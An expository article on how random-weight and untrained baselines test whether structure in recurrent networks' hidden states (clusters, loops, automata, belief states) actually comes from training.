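# Untrained and random-weight controls for claims about learned dynamics in recurrent neural networks

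## What a recurrent network takes from its input, and the controls that test for learning

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers train such networks on speech, text and control problems. Neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks and use them as models of brain circuits. The weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually record the hidden states and look for a pattern, such as clusters, closed loops, a line along which the state drifts as evidence builds up, or a map of probabilities. They tend to attribute any pattern they find to training.

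The order that researchers find in trained recurrent networks is sometimes learned, but some of it exists before training begins, because a network with random weights also responds to its input in an orderly way. To find out how much, researchers need to run the same analysis on a system that has not learned the task. There are several ways to build such a system, and they test different things.

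At each step $t$ a recurrent network computes

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $x_t$ the current input. In the simplest common version, which appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.rnn* (PyTorch is a widely used programming library for neural networks), the rule is in essence $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$. The matrix $W$ holds the recurrent weights, one for each ordered pair of hidden units. $U$ brings the input in, $b$ is a constant offset, and tanh squashes every unit's value into the range from −1 to 1. A readout, usually linear, turns the hidden state into an output. The path that $h_t$ follows as the inputs arrive is the hidden-state trajectory.

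Training adjusts $W$, $U$, $b$ and the readout to reduce the error, but it does not change the form of the update rule or the number of units. So any property that follows from the update rule and the inputs for most choices of weights is not evidence of learning.

### One unit that has learned nothing

Take a single hidden unit without the squashing function, and fix its recurrent weight at one half:

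$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Let every input be 0 or 1 and start from $h = 0$. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625. Unrolling the rule shows why:

$$h_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The state is the input history written as a binary number, newest digit first. It is below 1 after an input of 0 and at least 1 after an input of 1. The input before that determines which half of the range the state falls in, so the last two inputs divide the states into four non-overlapping ranges. A researcher who coloured the states by the last two inputs would see four distinct clusters, and could map the transitions between them and describe the result as a four-state machine.

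If the input 1, 0, 0 repeats forever, the state settles into the cycle 8/7, 4/7, 2/7 from any starting value. This happens because the gap between two states that receive the same input halves at every step, so it shrinks eightfold with each repetition of the input. Starting from 10, the state is within 0.003 of the cycle after four repetitions.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) contains the general proof. Suppose the network is contracting in some region that the state never leaves, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between any two states there by at most $\lambda < 1$. If the input repeats every $T$ steps, a full period multiplies distances by at most $\lambda^T$. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the region contains exactly one periodic orbit, and every starting state in the region converges to it. The paper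 offers this result as an explanation for loops in trained agents, but the proof assumes only contraction and a repeating input, so it also applies to untrained networks that meet those conditions.

### Reservoirs and the echo state property

One unit makes a poor memory for a linear readout. In the example above, the four ranges alternate between "previous input 0" and "previous input 1", so no single threshold on $h_t$ recovers the previous input. Many units with different mixtures of the past do better. Verzelli, Alippi and colleagues (2021), in *Input-to-State Representation in Linear Reservoirs Dynamics*, write the state of a linear network with a single input channel as

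$$h_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} W^k u\, x_{t-k}$$

where $u$ is the vector of input weights. Each past input leaves its own pattern across the units, and a readout can combine the units to pick out the pattern it needs.

In reservoir computing, the designer draws the recurrent weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the readout. Herbert Jaeger arrived at the idea with echo state networks, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues with "liquid state machines" built from spiking neurons (2002), and Peter Tiňo with a third variant.

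Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, connected 100 units sparsely and at random, with 95 per cent of the recurrent weights at zero and the rest at +0.4 or −0.4, and drove them with a sine wave. Every unit settled into a wave with the input's period but its own distorted shape. He discarded the first 100 of 300 steps and fitted the output weights by linear regression, so that the output would follow half the seventh power of the sine. The mean squared error on test data was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The network's activity forms a closed loop in the space of its units, and the readout from it is accurate, although no recurrent weight changed.

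For this to work, the state has to depend on the inputs and not on where the network happened to start. Jaeger defines the echo state property accordingly: the entire past input determines the current state uniquely. Gallicchio and Scardapane (2020), in *Deep Randomized Neural Networks*, state it as a limit. Start the same network in two different states, feed both copies the same sequence, and the distance between them goes to zero as the sequence grows. They also point out a consequence for anyone who uses random networks as controls. A contracting network separates input histories by their most recent items, which partly explains why reservoirs do well on so many tasks, and which marks out tasks where they should struggle. (The section on clusters and automata gives the bound behind this.)

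A tanh network has the property if the largest singular value of $W$ is below 1, because $W$ then stretches no vector and every step contracts. If the spectral radius of $W$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, exceeds 1, the property fails for any set of inputs that includes zero. Whether a network forgets its starting state therefore depends on its input as well as its weights. Jaeger's counterexample is a single tanh unit with recurrent weight 2. With no input, it has two stable states, near +0.96 and −0.96, and which one it settles into depends on where it started. If its input stays between 3 and 4, the unit contracts, because tanh is nearly flat there.

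### Gain, and what "untrained" already means

How long activity lasts in a random network depends partly on the spectral radius of its recurrent weight matrix $W$. Suppose the entries of $W$ are independent draws with mean zero and variance $g^2/H$, where $H$ is the number of hidden units and $g$ is the gain. *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* (2020) proves that the spectral radius of an $n \times n$ matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance one approaches $\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows. Multiplying such an $H \times H$ matrix by $g/\sqrt{H}$ gives $W$, so the spectral radius of $W$ approaches $g$ as $H$ grows.

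In a large network without input, activity dies away if the gain is below 1. Above 1, it would grow without limit in a linear network, but the squashing function keeps it bounded, and the network stays active on its own. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, analyzed this activity in a continuous-time model. Their theory, which is exact in the limit of infinitely many units, predicts a change from a stationary phase to a chaotic one at a critical gain, which is 1 for the usual tanh network. In the chaotic phase, two almost identical states drift apart. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, adds that the rate at which they drift apart rises gradually from zero in the original model, but that a different squashing function can make the onset of chaos abrupt. These results apply to networks without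 input; input can suppress the chaos, as the section on networks driven by noise describes.

Standard recipes for initial weights can make an untrained network chaotic. *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks* (Chatziafratis, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that feeds a single number back into itself through $k$ rectified units. It used Li and Yorke's strict definition of chaos, under which trajectories come arbitrarily close and separate again without end. The paper proved that under "He" initialisation, with weight variance $2/k$, the probability of chaos stays above some positive constant however wide the network is. The probability vanishes with much smaller variance and tends to one with much larger variance. In 10,000 draws from each of five recipes, using very small networks, the telltale sign of chaos appeared in 2.28 to 13.77 per cent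 of cases, depending on the recipe. These networks are one-dimensional maps without input, so the percentages do not carry over to a driven network of a hundred units, but they are reason enough to check an untrained network before assuming that it is quiet.

The most common default is quiet. PyTorch draws every weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{H}$ and $1/\sqrt{H}$. A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so each recurrent weight has variance $1/(3H)$, and the spectral radius of a large $W$ comes to

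$$\sqrt{H} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3H}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

This does not guarantee contraction at every step. *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* (2019) notes that the largest singular value of such a matrix tends to twice the spectral radius. Here that is about 1.15, so one step can stretch the gap between two states in some directions even though repeated steps shrink it. The difference seldom matters in practice, and Jaeger reports echo states in networks whose spectral radius was only marginally below 1.

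Verzelli and colleagues show that in a random linear network with spectral radius $\rho$, an input from $k$ steps back leaves a trace whose typical size is $\rho^k$ times that of the newest input. At the default radius of 0.58, the trace of an input from ten steps ago has faded to 0.4 per cent, whereas at 0.95 it would still be 60 per cent. If the inputs form a single channel and are independent of one another, the last three account for $1 - \rho^6$ of the variance in the hidden state, which is 96 per cent at 0.58. A default network of a thousand units driven this way will therefore look at most three-dimensional without any training.

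Gated networks are similar before training. At each step, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) multiplies its stored value by a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1. PyTorch draws the gate's weights from the same narrow range, so the gate starts near 0.5 for inputs of moderate size. An untrained LSTM is therefore roughly a large bank of units like the one in the worked example.

### Fixed points, Jacobians and principal components

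Most studies of trained networks describe the dynamics with a toolkit that *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) did much to establish. The analyst first looks for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network maps to themselves under a constant input. An optimiser finds them by minimising the speed of the state, starting from many points along real trajectories. It also finds slow points, where the state barely moves. The analyst then computes the Jacobian at each point, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, which describes how small displacements evolve. With the update rule used here, displacements shrink along directions whose eigenvalue has absolute value below 1 and grow along those where it is above 1. When an eigenvalue is very close to 1, the state stays where an input has pushed it along that direction, and a connected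 row of points with such an eigenvalue forms a line attractor.

For display, the analyst projects the states onto their first two or three principal components, the directions in which they vary most. This can mislead, because low-dimensional input alone can produce an orderly plot (see the 96 per cent figure above).

A contracting random network can produce clusters and loops, but it can't have several stable states under the same constant input, because it has exactly one fixed point for each such input. Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to hold three independent bits and found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Because these eight stable states exist under the same input, the trained network isn't contracting, which rules out the explanation that its state only reflects recent inputs.

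### Four claims that one picture can support

Papers on hidden states make claims of at least four kinds, often on the strength of the same plot.

The weakest claim is that *information is present*, meaning that some readout can recover a variable from the hidden state. Random networks often pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that trained linear readouts on BERT, a transformer language model with no recurrent state, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer of the trained model beat chance by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from 100 copies of the model with fresh random weights. When the readouts classified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The information was present in every case, but the comparison undermined the claim that training put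 it there. The paper also distinguishes what a readout can decode from what the network computes, which reports often conflate.

A stronger claim is that *geometry matches*, meaning that the distances or directions among hidden states correspond to those among other objects, such as routes through a maze or the belief states of an ideal observer. Researchers measure the match with regression, correlations between distances, or canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear projections of two data sets that correlate best.

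Unlike these two, the claim that *dynamics match* concerns how the network gets from one state to the next: its fixed points, their stability, and the speed of decay. Two networks can trace the same loop while one follows a repeating input and the other generates the rhythm itself. When the input stops, the network that was following it, which is contracting, settles to rest, while the other keeps cycling.

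The last claim is that *the structure is used*, meaning that the network's behaviour depends on it. Establishing this takes an intervention, because comparison with random networks cannot do it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports an intervention on a maze-running agent. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route when it started with a blank hidden state, and about 50 when it started with a state copied from a finished run. Randomising the directions that correlated best with behaviour brought the figure back to 250, whereas randomising all the other directions left it at 50. This is good evidence that the structure is used, but it does not show that the structure was learned. The loop in Jaeger's reservoir, for example, was used without having been learned.

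### Five controls

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | architecture, inputs, starting weights | every change that training made | that training produced the structure |
| Reservoir with tuned gain and refitted readout | architecture, inputs, a trained readout | learned recurrent weights | that the result needs learned recurrent weights |
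| Shuffled weights | the values of the trained weights | which units each weight connects | that the arrangement of the weights matters |
| Shuffled input | the trained network, the frequency of each input | the order of inputs in time | that the structure depends on that order |
| Artificial random states | number of dimensions, sequence of outputs | recurrence, input history, continuity in time | that the match exceeds what dimension and correct outputs produce |

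The **untrained network** is the easiest control to run. If it shows the structure, training did not create it. The absence of the structure is harder to interpret. At a spectral radius of 0.58, the untrained network retains its input for only a few steps, so training may have done little more than raise the gain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in transformers in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained models with the same models at their initial weights, and with models given new random weights matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the models with matched weights behaved more like the trained models than those with initial weights did. The researchers suspect that the overall size of the weights is responsible.

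A reservoir with tuned gain meets that objection, because the experimenter searches for the gain at which the random network does best. Gallicchio and Scardapane recommend starting near the edge of stability, with a spectral radius just under 1, where memory lasts longest. The readout also needs refitting, because the trained network's readout was fitted to the trained hidden states and would fail on random ones regardless of the information they contain. This reintroduces some learning. A large reservoir with a flexible readout can decode a great deal, so the comparison is fair only if both networks have the same number of units and the same kind of readout.

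**Shuffling the trained weights** keeps their distribution exactly but does not hold the spectral radius constant. If the weights average close to zero, the shuffled matrix behaves like a random one, with a spectral radius near $\sqrt{H}$ times their standard deviation. Training may have coordinated many small weights to produce one eigenvalue close to 1, which shuffling removes. Losing a line attractor after shuffling is therefore evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters, but it does not show how much of that arrangement was needed.

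**Shuffled input** is the control that people most easily misread. In the worked example, scrambling the sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 removes the loop, even though the unit never learned anything. The loop's disappearance shows only that it depends on the order of the inputs. A structure that survives shuffling is more informative. The split at 1 between states that follow a 0 and states that follow a 1 survives any scrambling, which shows that it reflects the latest input. To separate learning from order, an experimenter also has to shuffle the input to an untrained network.

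**Artificial random states** are generated without running a recurrent network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* draws a fresh random vector for every step of a real run and adjusts it until the readout would choose the same action as the trained agent. The resulting 10,000 sequences correlated with behaviour along only about three dimensions, compared with more than ten for the trained agent. Many dimensions and correct actions are therefore not enough to produce the trained agent's match with behaviour. The paper describes the baseline as an untrained recurrent network, but its algorithm has no recurrent step, so the artificial states hold no trace of earlier inputs, as the states of any reservoir would. The control does not test whether an ordinary random network, driven by the same observations, would match behaviour just as well as the trained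 agent.

Whichever control an experimenter picks, one random draw is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the arithmetic. Build $B$ random networks, count the number $n$ that score at least as well as the trained one, and take

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

as the probability of such a result by chance. With 20 random networks the smallest attainable value is 0.048. With a single untrained network, still a common choice, it is one half.

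## Clusters in hidden states read as the states of an automaton

A finite-state machine, or automaton, has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. If some states count as "accepting", the strings that leave the machine in one of them form the language it recognises. A language is regular if a finite-state machine recognises it. For example, the strings with an even number of a's form a regular language, which a machine with two states can recognise.

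Around 1990, several groups trained recurrent networks on strings from regular languages and then looked for the corresponding automata in the hidden states. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) found clusters in the hidden states and interpreted them as the states of the automaton that had generated the strings. Giles and colleagues (1992) and Watrous and Kuhn (1992) extracted complete automata. Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, describe four steps that such methods share. The analyst divides the hidden-state space into regions, usually by clustering, and runs strings through the network to record its states and outputs. The analyst then builds a transition table from the observed moves between regions and uses a standard algorithm to merge states that would give the same outputs for every future input.

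### Kolen's objections to extraction

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that clustering hidden states to extract an automaton can produce one where none exists. In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both. Clustering instead groups hidden states by distance, and nearby states may produce different outputs after the same continuation.

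Kolen's example was a network of three tanh units with no input, whose output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any clustering method would put in a single cluster. For six steps all the points gave the same output. At the seventh they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network's activity occupies. Because of this sensitivity to initial conditions, a machine extracted from the network would seem to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic. Using smaller clusters would only delay the split.

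He also objected that the choice of regions can create the description. If an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l), the record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of nearly the same length. Records from wheels turning at many different speeds make up a language in which the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one. No finite-state machine can recognise that language, because the count can be arbitrarily large. Describing it requires a context-free grammar, the kind that can describe nested brackets. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a more complex class.

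Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, responded by extracting machines at two resolutions. If a network behaves as a finite-state machine, the extracted machine should stop growing once the grid is fine enough. They trained networks with two hidden units on seven small sets of strings, which Masaru Tomita devised in 1982 and which are now a standard benchmark. They then extracted machines on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. When the networks had first learned their training strings, five of the seven gave machines with more states on the finer grid, in one case 881 rather than 341. With further training, two of the five settled into machines of three and four states, but the other three had not settled after 10,000 passes through the data.

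The change could be abrupt. One network went from a machine of up to 2,564 states to one of four states in a single pass, while its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. In another network, the hidden states formed no obvious clusters, and its machine shrank from 21 states on the coarse grid to seven on the fine one. Blair and Pollack took this as a sign that the network's language was regular but that only a fine grid reveals this. If they are right, a network can implement an automaton without forming visible clusters.

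### Clusters without training

Clusters can also appear in a network that has learned no automaton. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists use in experiments on implicit learning. Their diagram of the hidden states before training already showed clusters grouped by the most recent letter, yet they later attributed the clusters to training.

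Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tested that explanation on an untrained network of two sigmoid units with weights drawn from a normal distribution. He ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through it. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters, which determine the automaton's state in the Reber grammar, so the untrained network's clusters corresponded to the automaton's states. A second architecture, in which each letter selects its own recurrent weights, gave a similar result. Kolen showed only one random draw of each architecture, but his explanation is general. The maps that the letters apply to the hidden state shrink distances, so the most recent letters affect it most. He added that an analyst can always attach the right labels to a random network's clusters after the fact.

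Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this explanation into a bound. Take a network of $N$ sigmoid units, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Each input symbol $s$ defines a map $f_s$ from the current hidden state to the next. Suppose all these maps are contractions, so that for some constant $C < 1$ and any two states $x$ and $y$,

$$|f_s(x) - f_s(y)| \le C\,|x - y|.$$

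Now take two histories that differ at first but end in the same $r$ symbols. When the shared ending begins, the network is in one of two states, $x$ or $y$, depending on the history. Both lie inside a cube with sides of length 1 in $N$ dimensions, so they are at most $\sqrt{N}$ apart, the length of the cube's diagonal. Every shared symbol multiplies the distance by at most $C$. After all $r$ of them,

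$$|x_r - y_r| \le C^r \sqrt{N}.$$

The paper gives no value of $C$ for its own networks, but its set-up is enough for an estimate. The networks have 16 units, and their initial weights are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives each weight a variance of 1/12. One step multiplies a small displacement by the recurrent weight matrix and then by the slopes of the sigmoid, which never exceed 1/4. The largest singular value of a random matrix of this kind is about $2\sqrt{16}\sqrt{1/12} \approx 2.3$, so

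$$C \approx \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2.3 \approx 0.58.$$

The factor of 0.58 matches the spectral radius of PyTorch's default weights only by coincidence. After ten shared symbols, any two states are at most $0.58^{10} \times 4$, or about 0.02, apart. Distances usually shrink faster, by a factor of about 0.29 per symbol, because the matrix stretches a typical displacement only half as much as in the worst case.

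The bound explains why histories with the same ending lie close together. The input weights keep other histories apart by pushing the state in a different direction for each symbol. In these networks, two states lie roughly 0.4 apart if their last symbols differ, 0.1 apart if their last symbols match but the ones before differ, and 0.03 apart if their last two symbols match. The states therefore form clusters within clusters, grouped first by the newest symbol. Tiňo and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the clusters are fractal and that their dimension is bounded by the entropy of the input source, rescaled by factors that depend on the network's parameters. An intricate fractal in the hidden states may therefore reflect only the variety of the input.

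The bound also limits what Blair and Pollack's test can show about training. Suppose the states of a contracting network all stay at least a distance $\delta$ from the threshold between "accept" and "reject". Once $C^L\sqrt{N}$ is smaller than $\delta$, the last $L$ symbols alone determine the output, so a finite-state machine that tracks those symbols can reproduce it. An untrained network of this kind would therefore give a stable machine at any sufficiently fine resolution.

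### Neural prediction machines

A model that predicts the next symbol from the last $L$ symbols is a Markov model of order $L$. With four symbols and $L = 5$, it has 1,024 contexts, most of them too rare to yield good estimates. A variable-length Markov model reduces this number by using a longer context only where the extra symbol changes the prediction enough to matter. In English, for example, q is nearly always followed by u, so the letters before the q add little to the prediction.

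If untrained clusters correspond to recent symbols, they should predict about as well as such a model. To find out, Tiňo and colleagues built what they call neural prediction machines:

1. Drive the network with the training sequence, keeping its weights fixed, and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Run k-means clustering on the recorded states to find a chosen number of centres, and assign each state to the nearest one.
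3. Drive the network with the training sequence again and count, for each centre $i$, how often each symbol $a$ comes next. Call this count $N(i,a)$.
4. Convert the counts into probabilities, with a small correction for symbols that have not yet followed a given centre. With $A$ symbols in the alphabet,

$$P(a \mid i) = \frac{N(i,a) + 1/A}{\sum_b N(i,b) + 1}.$$

To predict a new sequence, the machine keeps running the network, finds the centre nearest to the current hidden state and looks up that centre's probabilities. The clusters replace only the output layer, and the network still updates the state. The method therefore needs no extracted transition table and avoids the false randomness that Kolen found in such tables. K-means places more centres where hidden states are dense. In a contracting network, these are the regions where many histories share a long ending, so the machine uses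 longer contexts for common endings, whether or not they improve the prediction.

The researchers compared these machines with variable-length Markov models and fully trained networks on two sequences. The machines could use up to 300 centres, and the Markov models up to 300 contexts. The network results are averages over ten runs. The score is the average surprise per symbol, scaled so that 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is uniform guessing among the four symbols.

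| Model | Chaotic laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network, own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Prediction machine from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The laser data were 10,000 successive changes in the intensity of a real laser in a chaotic regime, sorted into four symbols for large and small rises and falls. The first 8,000 were used for training and the rest for testing. The untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one, scoring 0.17 against 0.14. These scores correspond to giving the correct next symbol a probability of 79 and 82 per cent respectively (as a geometric mean). The clusters in the untrained network also beat the Markov model.

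The recursive language was chosen as a contrast. Each string starts with 1s and 2s in any order, then matches them in reverse order with a 3 for every 1 and a 4 for every 2, as in 1243 or 122443. Completing a string correctly requires remembering its entire first half, so no model with a fixed memory can predict every string. Because the first half is random, even a perfect predictor would score 0.477. Training lowered the network's score from 0.68 to 0.52, closing roughly four fifths of the gap between the untrained machine and the best possible score. The Markov model scored 0.62, closing less than a third of that gap.

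The untrained machine still learns from the data. It has 900 free numbers, from four probabilities at each of 300 centres, whereas the network's own output layer has 68 weights. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the machines extracted before and after training, which use the hidden states in the same way. Training improved their scores from 0.17 to 0.14 on the laser and from 0.68 to 0.51 on the recursive language. The researchers monitored scores on the test sequence during training and had no separate validation set, so the absolute scores may be somewhat too good.

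Tiňo and colleagues advise anyone who trains a recurrent network on symbols to use both the Markov model and the machine extracted before training as null models. Both are needed because the stronger null model differed between datasets. On the laser data, someone using only the Markov model would have attributed an improvement of 0.06 to training, although the random network already provided half of it. On the recursive language, the Markov model was the stronger of the two.

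### States that a fading memory cannot hold

The null models fail on tasks that depend on a symbol seen much earlier. Suppose a network must accept only strings that start with b and end with a. Two strings that end with a and differ only in their first symbol need different answers, however long they are, but a contracting network brings their states together. At the estimated $C$ of 0.58, 100 shared symbols leave a 16-unit network's two states at most about $10^{-23}$ apart. This is far below the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so no readout can recover the first symbol.

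Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained networks of 20 tanh units on this language and eight other regular languages. During training, they added noise to each unit's input in proportion to the unit's previous activity. A tanh unit transmits noise when it is near the middle of its range and suppresses it near −1 or +1, where the curve is flat. Training therefore drove the active units to the extremes, and the rest became inactive. On one of Tomita's languages, which forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, four units stayed active and the hidden states formed eight tight clusters. Given the same symbol, every state in a cluster moved to the same next cluster. Merging the equivalent clusters produced the smallest automaton for the task, which has five states.

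The researchers then tested 20 networks per problem on strings of a million symbols, although no training string had been longer than 100. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent throughout, both on Tomita's language and on the one that requires the first symbol. An LSTM trained on the same problems began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita's language and much earlier on the other. When the researchers used random noise to push the state out of a cluster, it returned to the expected sequence of clusters within a few steps.

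This answers Kolen's worry about sensitivity to initial conditions, at least for networks trained in this way, and it rules out a fading memory. It does not rule out every random network, since a network with large random weights can also have several stable states. But to get every answer right, such a network would have to switch between those states at the right symbols, and drawing weights at random does not ensure that.

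Some tasks in the study are weaker evidence than others. The networks also learned to add two numbers in base 4, digit by digit, and formed 14 clean clusters. This task only requires the network to remember whether to carry a 1. A pair of digits always produces a carry if its sum is 4 or more and never does if its sum is 2 or less. The previous carry matters only when the sum is exactly 3, which happens one time in four with random digits. The last five pairs therefore determine the carry 99.9 per cent of the time, so a network with a short fading memory could score nearly as well.

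### Later extraction studies and their controls

More recent studies have tested extraction on many more networks, but mostly without the null models that Tiňo and colleagues recommended. The largest test of whether clusters match automaton states is in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, by Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023). They trained networks of four types on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. For each clustering they computed an "ambiguity" score, which is zero when all the hidden states in each cluster correspond to the same automaton state.

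K-means reached zero ambiguity in 58 per cent of the networks when it used eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states, but in only 49 of the 1,350 when it used exactly as many. Another clustering method reached zero in nearly all of them, but it used an average of 391 clusters for about 2,500 points, so it hardly grouped them. A later version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), added context-free languages and found that the clusters matched much less well for these.

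The 2023 study reports no untrained control, and it needs one because it uses so many clusters. For a four-state automaton over two symbols, it uses 32 clusters, enough for one per possible sequence of the last five symbols. A random network could therefore reach zero ambiguity in any language where those five symbols determine the automaton's state, as two letters do in the Reber grammar. The study does track ambiguity during training, which is the closest it comes to a control. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 for the three network types shown. This is decent evidence that training makes the clusters less ambiguous, but it does not show how ambiguous they were at the start.

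Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also compared stages of training. Their method starts with a tree that has a separate state for every string prefix, and merges two states if the network classifies both the same way and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. It recovered the correct automaton in every run for six of Tomita's seven languages, and in three of five runs for the remaining one. Networks trained for 20 passes yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings than networks trained for two, although both had perfect accuracy. The extra training apparently merged redundant states inside the network. The paper reports no random-weight control. One would first need a new readout, because the method copies the network's classifications, and an untrained network's classifications are arbitrary.

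Frank and Jacobsson extracted machines from networks with random recurrent weights. They compared two echo state networks on predicting the next word in sentences from a 26-word artificial language. Both networks had 100 hidden units and the same fixed random recurrent weights, with a spectral radius of 0.95. In one network, they set the input weights from counts of which words occurred next to each other in the training text, so nouns had weights similar to those of other nouns, and verbs to those of other verbs. The other network had the same input weights in shuffled order.

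The extraction algorithm starts with a single state and keeps splitting and merging states until every transition is deterministic. For the network with meaningful input weights, it finished after three rounds with a six-state machine. That machine made no ungrammatical predictions in 5,400 sentences, half of which put nouns in positions they had never occupied in training. For the network with shuffled input weights, the machine had seven states after two rounds and was still far from deterministic. Further rounds produced a very large machine that was hard to interpret.

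Both networks had the same random recurrent weights, so learned recurrent weights cannot explain the clean automaton. It came from a readout trained on the task and input weights that already sorted words by grammatical category. The automaton was easy to extract, though, because all 5,400 sentences followed a single pattern (noun, verb, noun, "that", noun, verb, end). The six states are little more than positions in that pattern.

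## Belief states in networks trained to predict reward

In the regular languages of the previous section, the symbols seen so far determine the automaton's state exactly, but many tasks leave the state uncertain. When a mouse smells an odour that usually precedes a drop of water, it cannot know whether the water will come this time. It can at best assign a probability to each possibility. The belief state is the set of these probabilities, one for each hidden state of the process, given everything observed so far.

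Beliefs are useful for predicting reward, so a network trained only to predict reward might come to compute them. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on simulated odour experiments in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, and ran the same analyses on networks with random recurrent weights. They could decode beliefs from the random networks too, so only the dynamics distinguished the trained networks from the random ones.

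### The belief update and the two tasks

Suppose a process moves among $K$ hidden states and produces an observation $o_t$ at each step. The belief in state $i$ is

$$b_t(i) = P(s_t = i \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t = i) \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(s_t = i \mid s_{t-1} = j)\, b_{t-1}(j).$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the previous belief. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the current observation, so the update has the same form as a recurrent network's.

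The two tasks come from experiments on mice by Starkweather and colleagues (2017). In the simulated version, each step lasts 200 milliseconds. An odour arrives, and a reward follows 6 to 14 steps later, most often after about 10. At least 10 more steps pass before the next odour, which then has a one-in-eight chance of arriving at each step. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it doesn't come on 10 per cent of trials. Of the process's 25 hidden states, 14 represent the number of steps since the odour while a reward is still due, and the other 11 represent the wait for the next odour.

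In Task 1, a reward always follows an odour. In Task 2, the probability that a reward will come starts at 90 per cent, drops to just under 80 per cent after ten steps without one, and reaches zero after fourteen. A late reward is therefore less surprising than an early one in Task 1 and more surprising in Task 2. The mice's dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a reward prediction error, responded less to later rewards in Task 1 and more to later rewards in Task 2.

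### What training on value added

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks for each task. Each had 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The only output was an estimate of value, the expected sum of future rewards, with each further step of delay reducing a reward's weight by a factor $\gamma = 0.93$. Training reduced the square of the prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t,$$

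where $r_t$ is the reward and $\hat V_t$ the network's estimate. Nothing in the training signal mentioned beliefs. In these tasks the true value is a weighted sum of the beliefs, so a network that computed beliefs could easily get the value from them, but other representations might serve as well.

After training, the networks' prediction errors nearly matched those of a model that computes exact beliefs, and they showed the same contrast between tasks as the dopamine neurons. To test whether the hidden states had also come to resemble beliefs, the researchers fitted a linear map from the 50 units to the 25 probabilities and scored it on new trials. The map explained 0.61 of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 0.67 in Task 2. A new map fitted to the same networks before training explained 0.38 and 0.41. Training clearly improved the scores, but the untrained networks had already reached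 about three fifths of the final values.

A second analysis fitted a classifier to recover the true hidden state from the network's activity. No classifier can beat the exact beliefs on average, so the exact beliefs give the upper limit on performance. Classifiers fitted to the trained networks came close to this limit and did much better than those fitted to the untrained ones.

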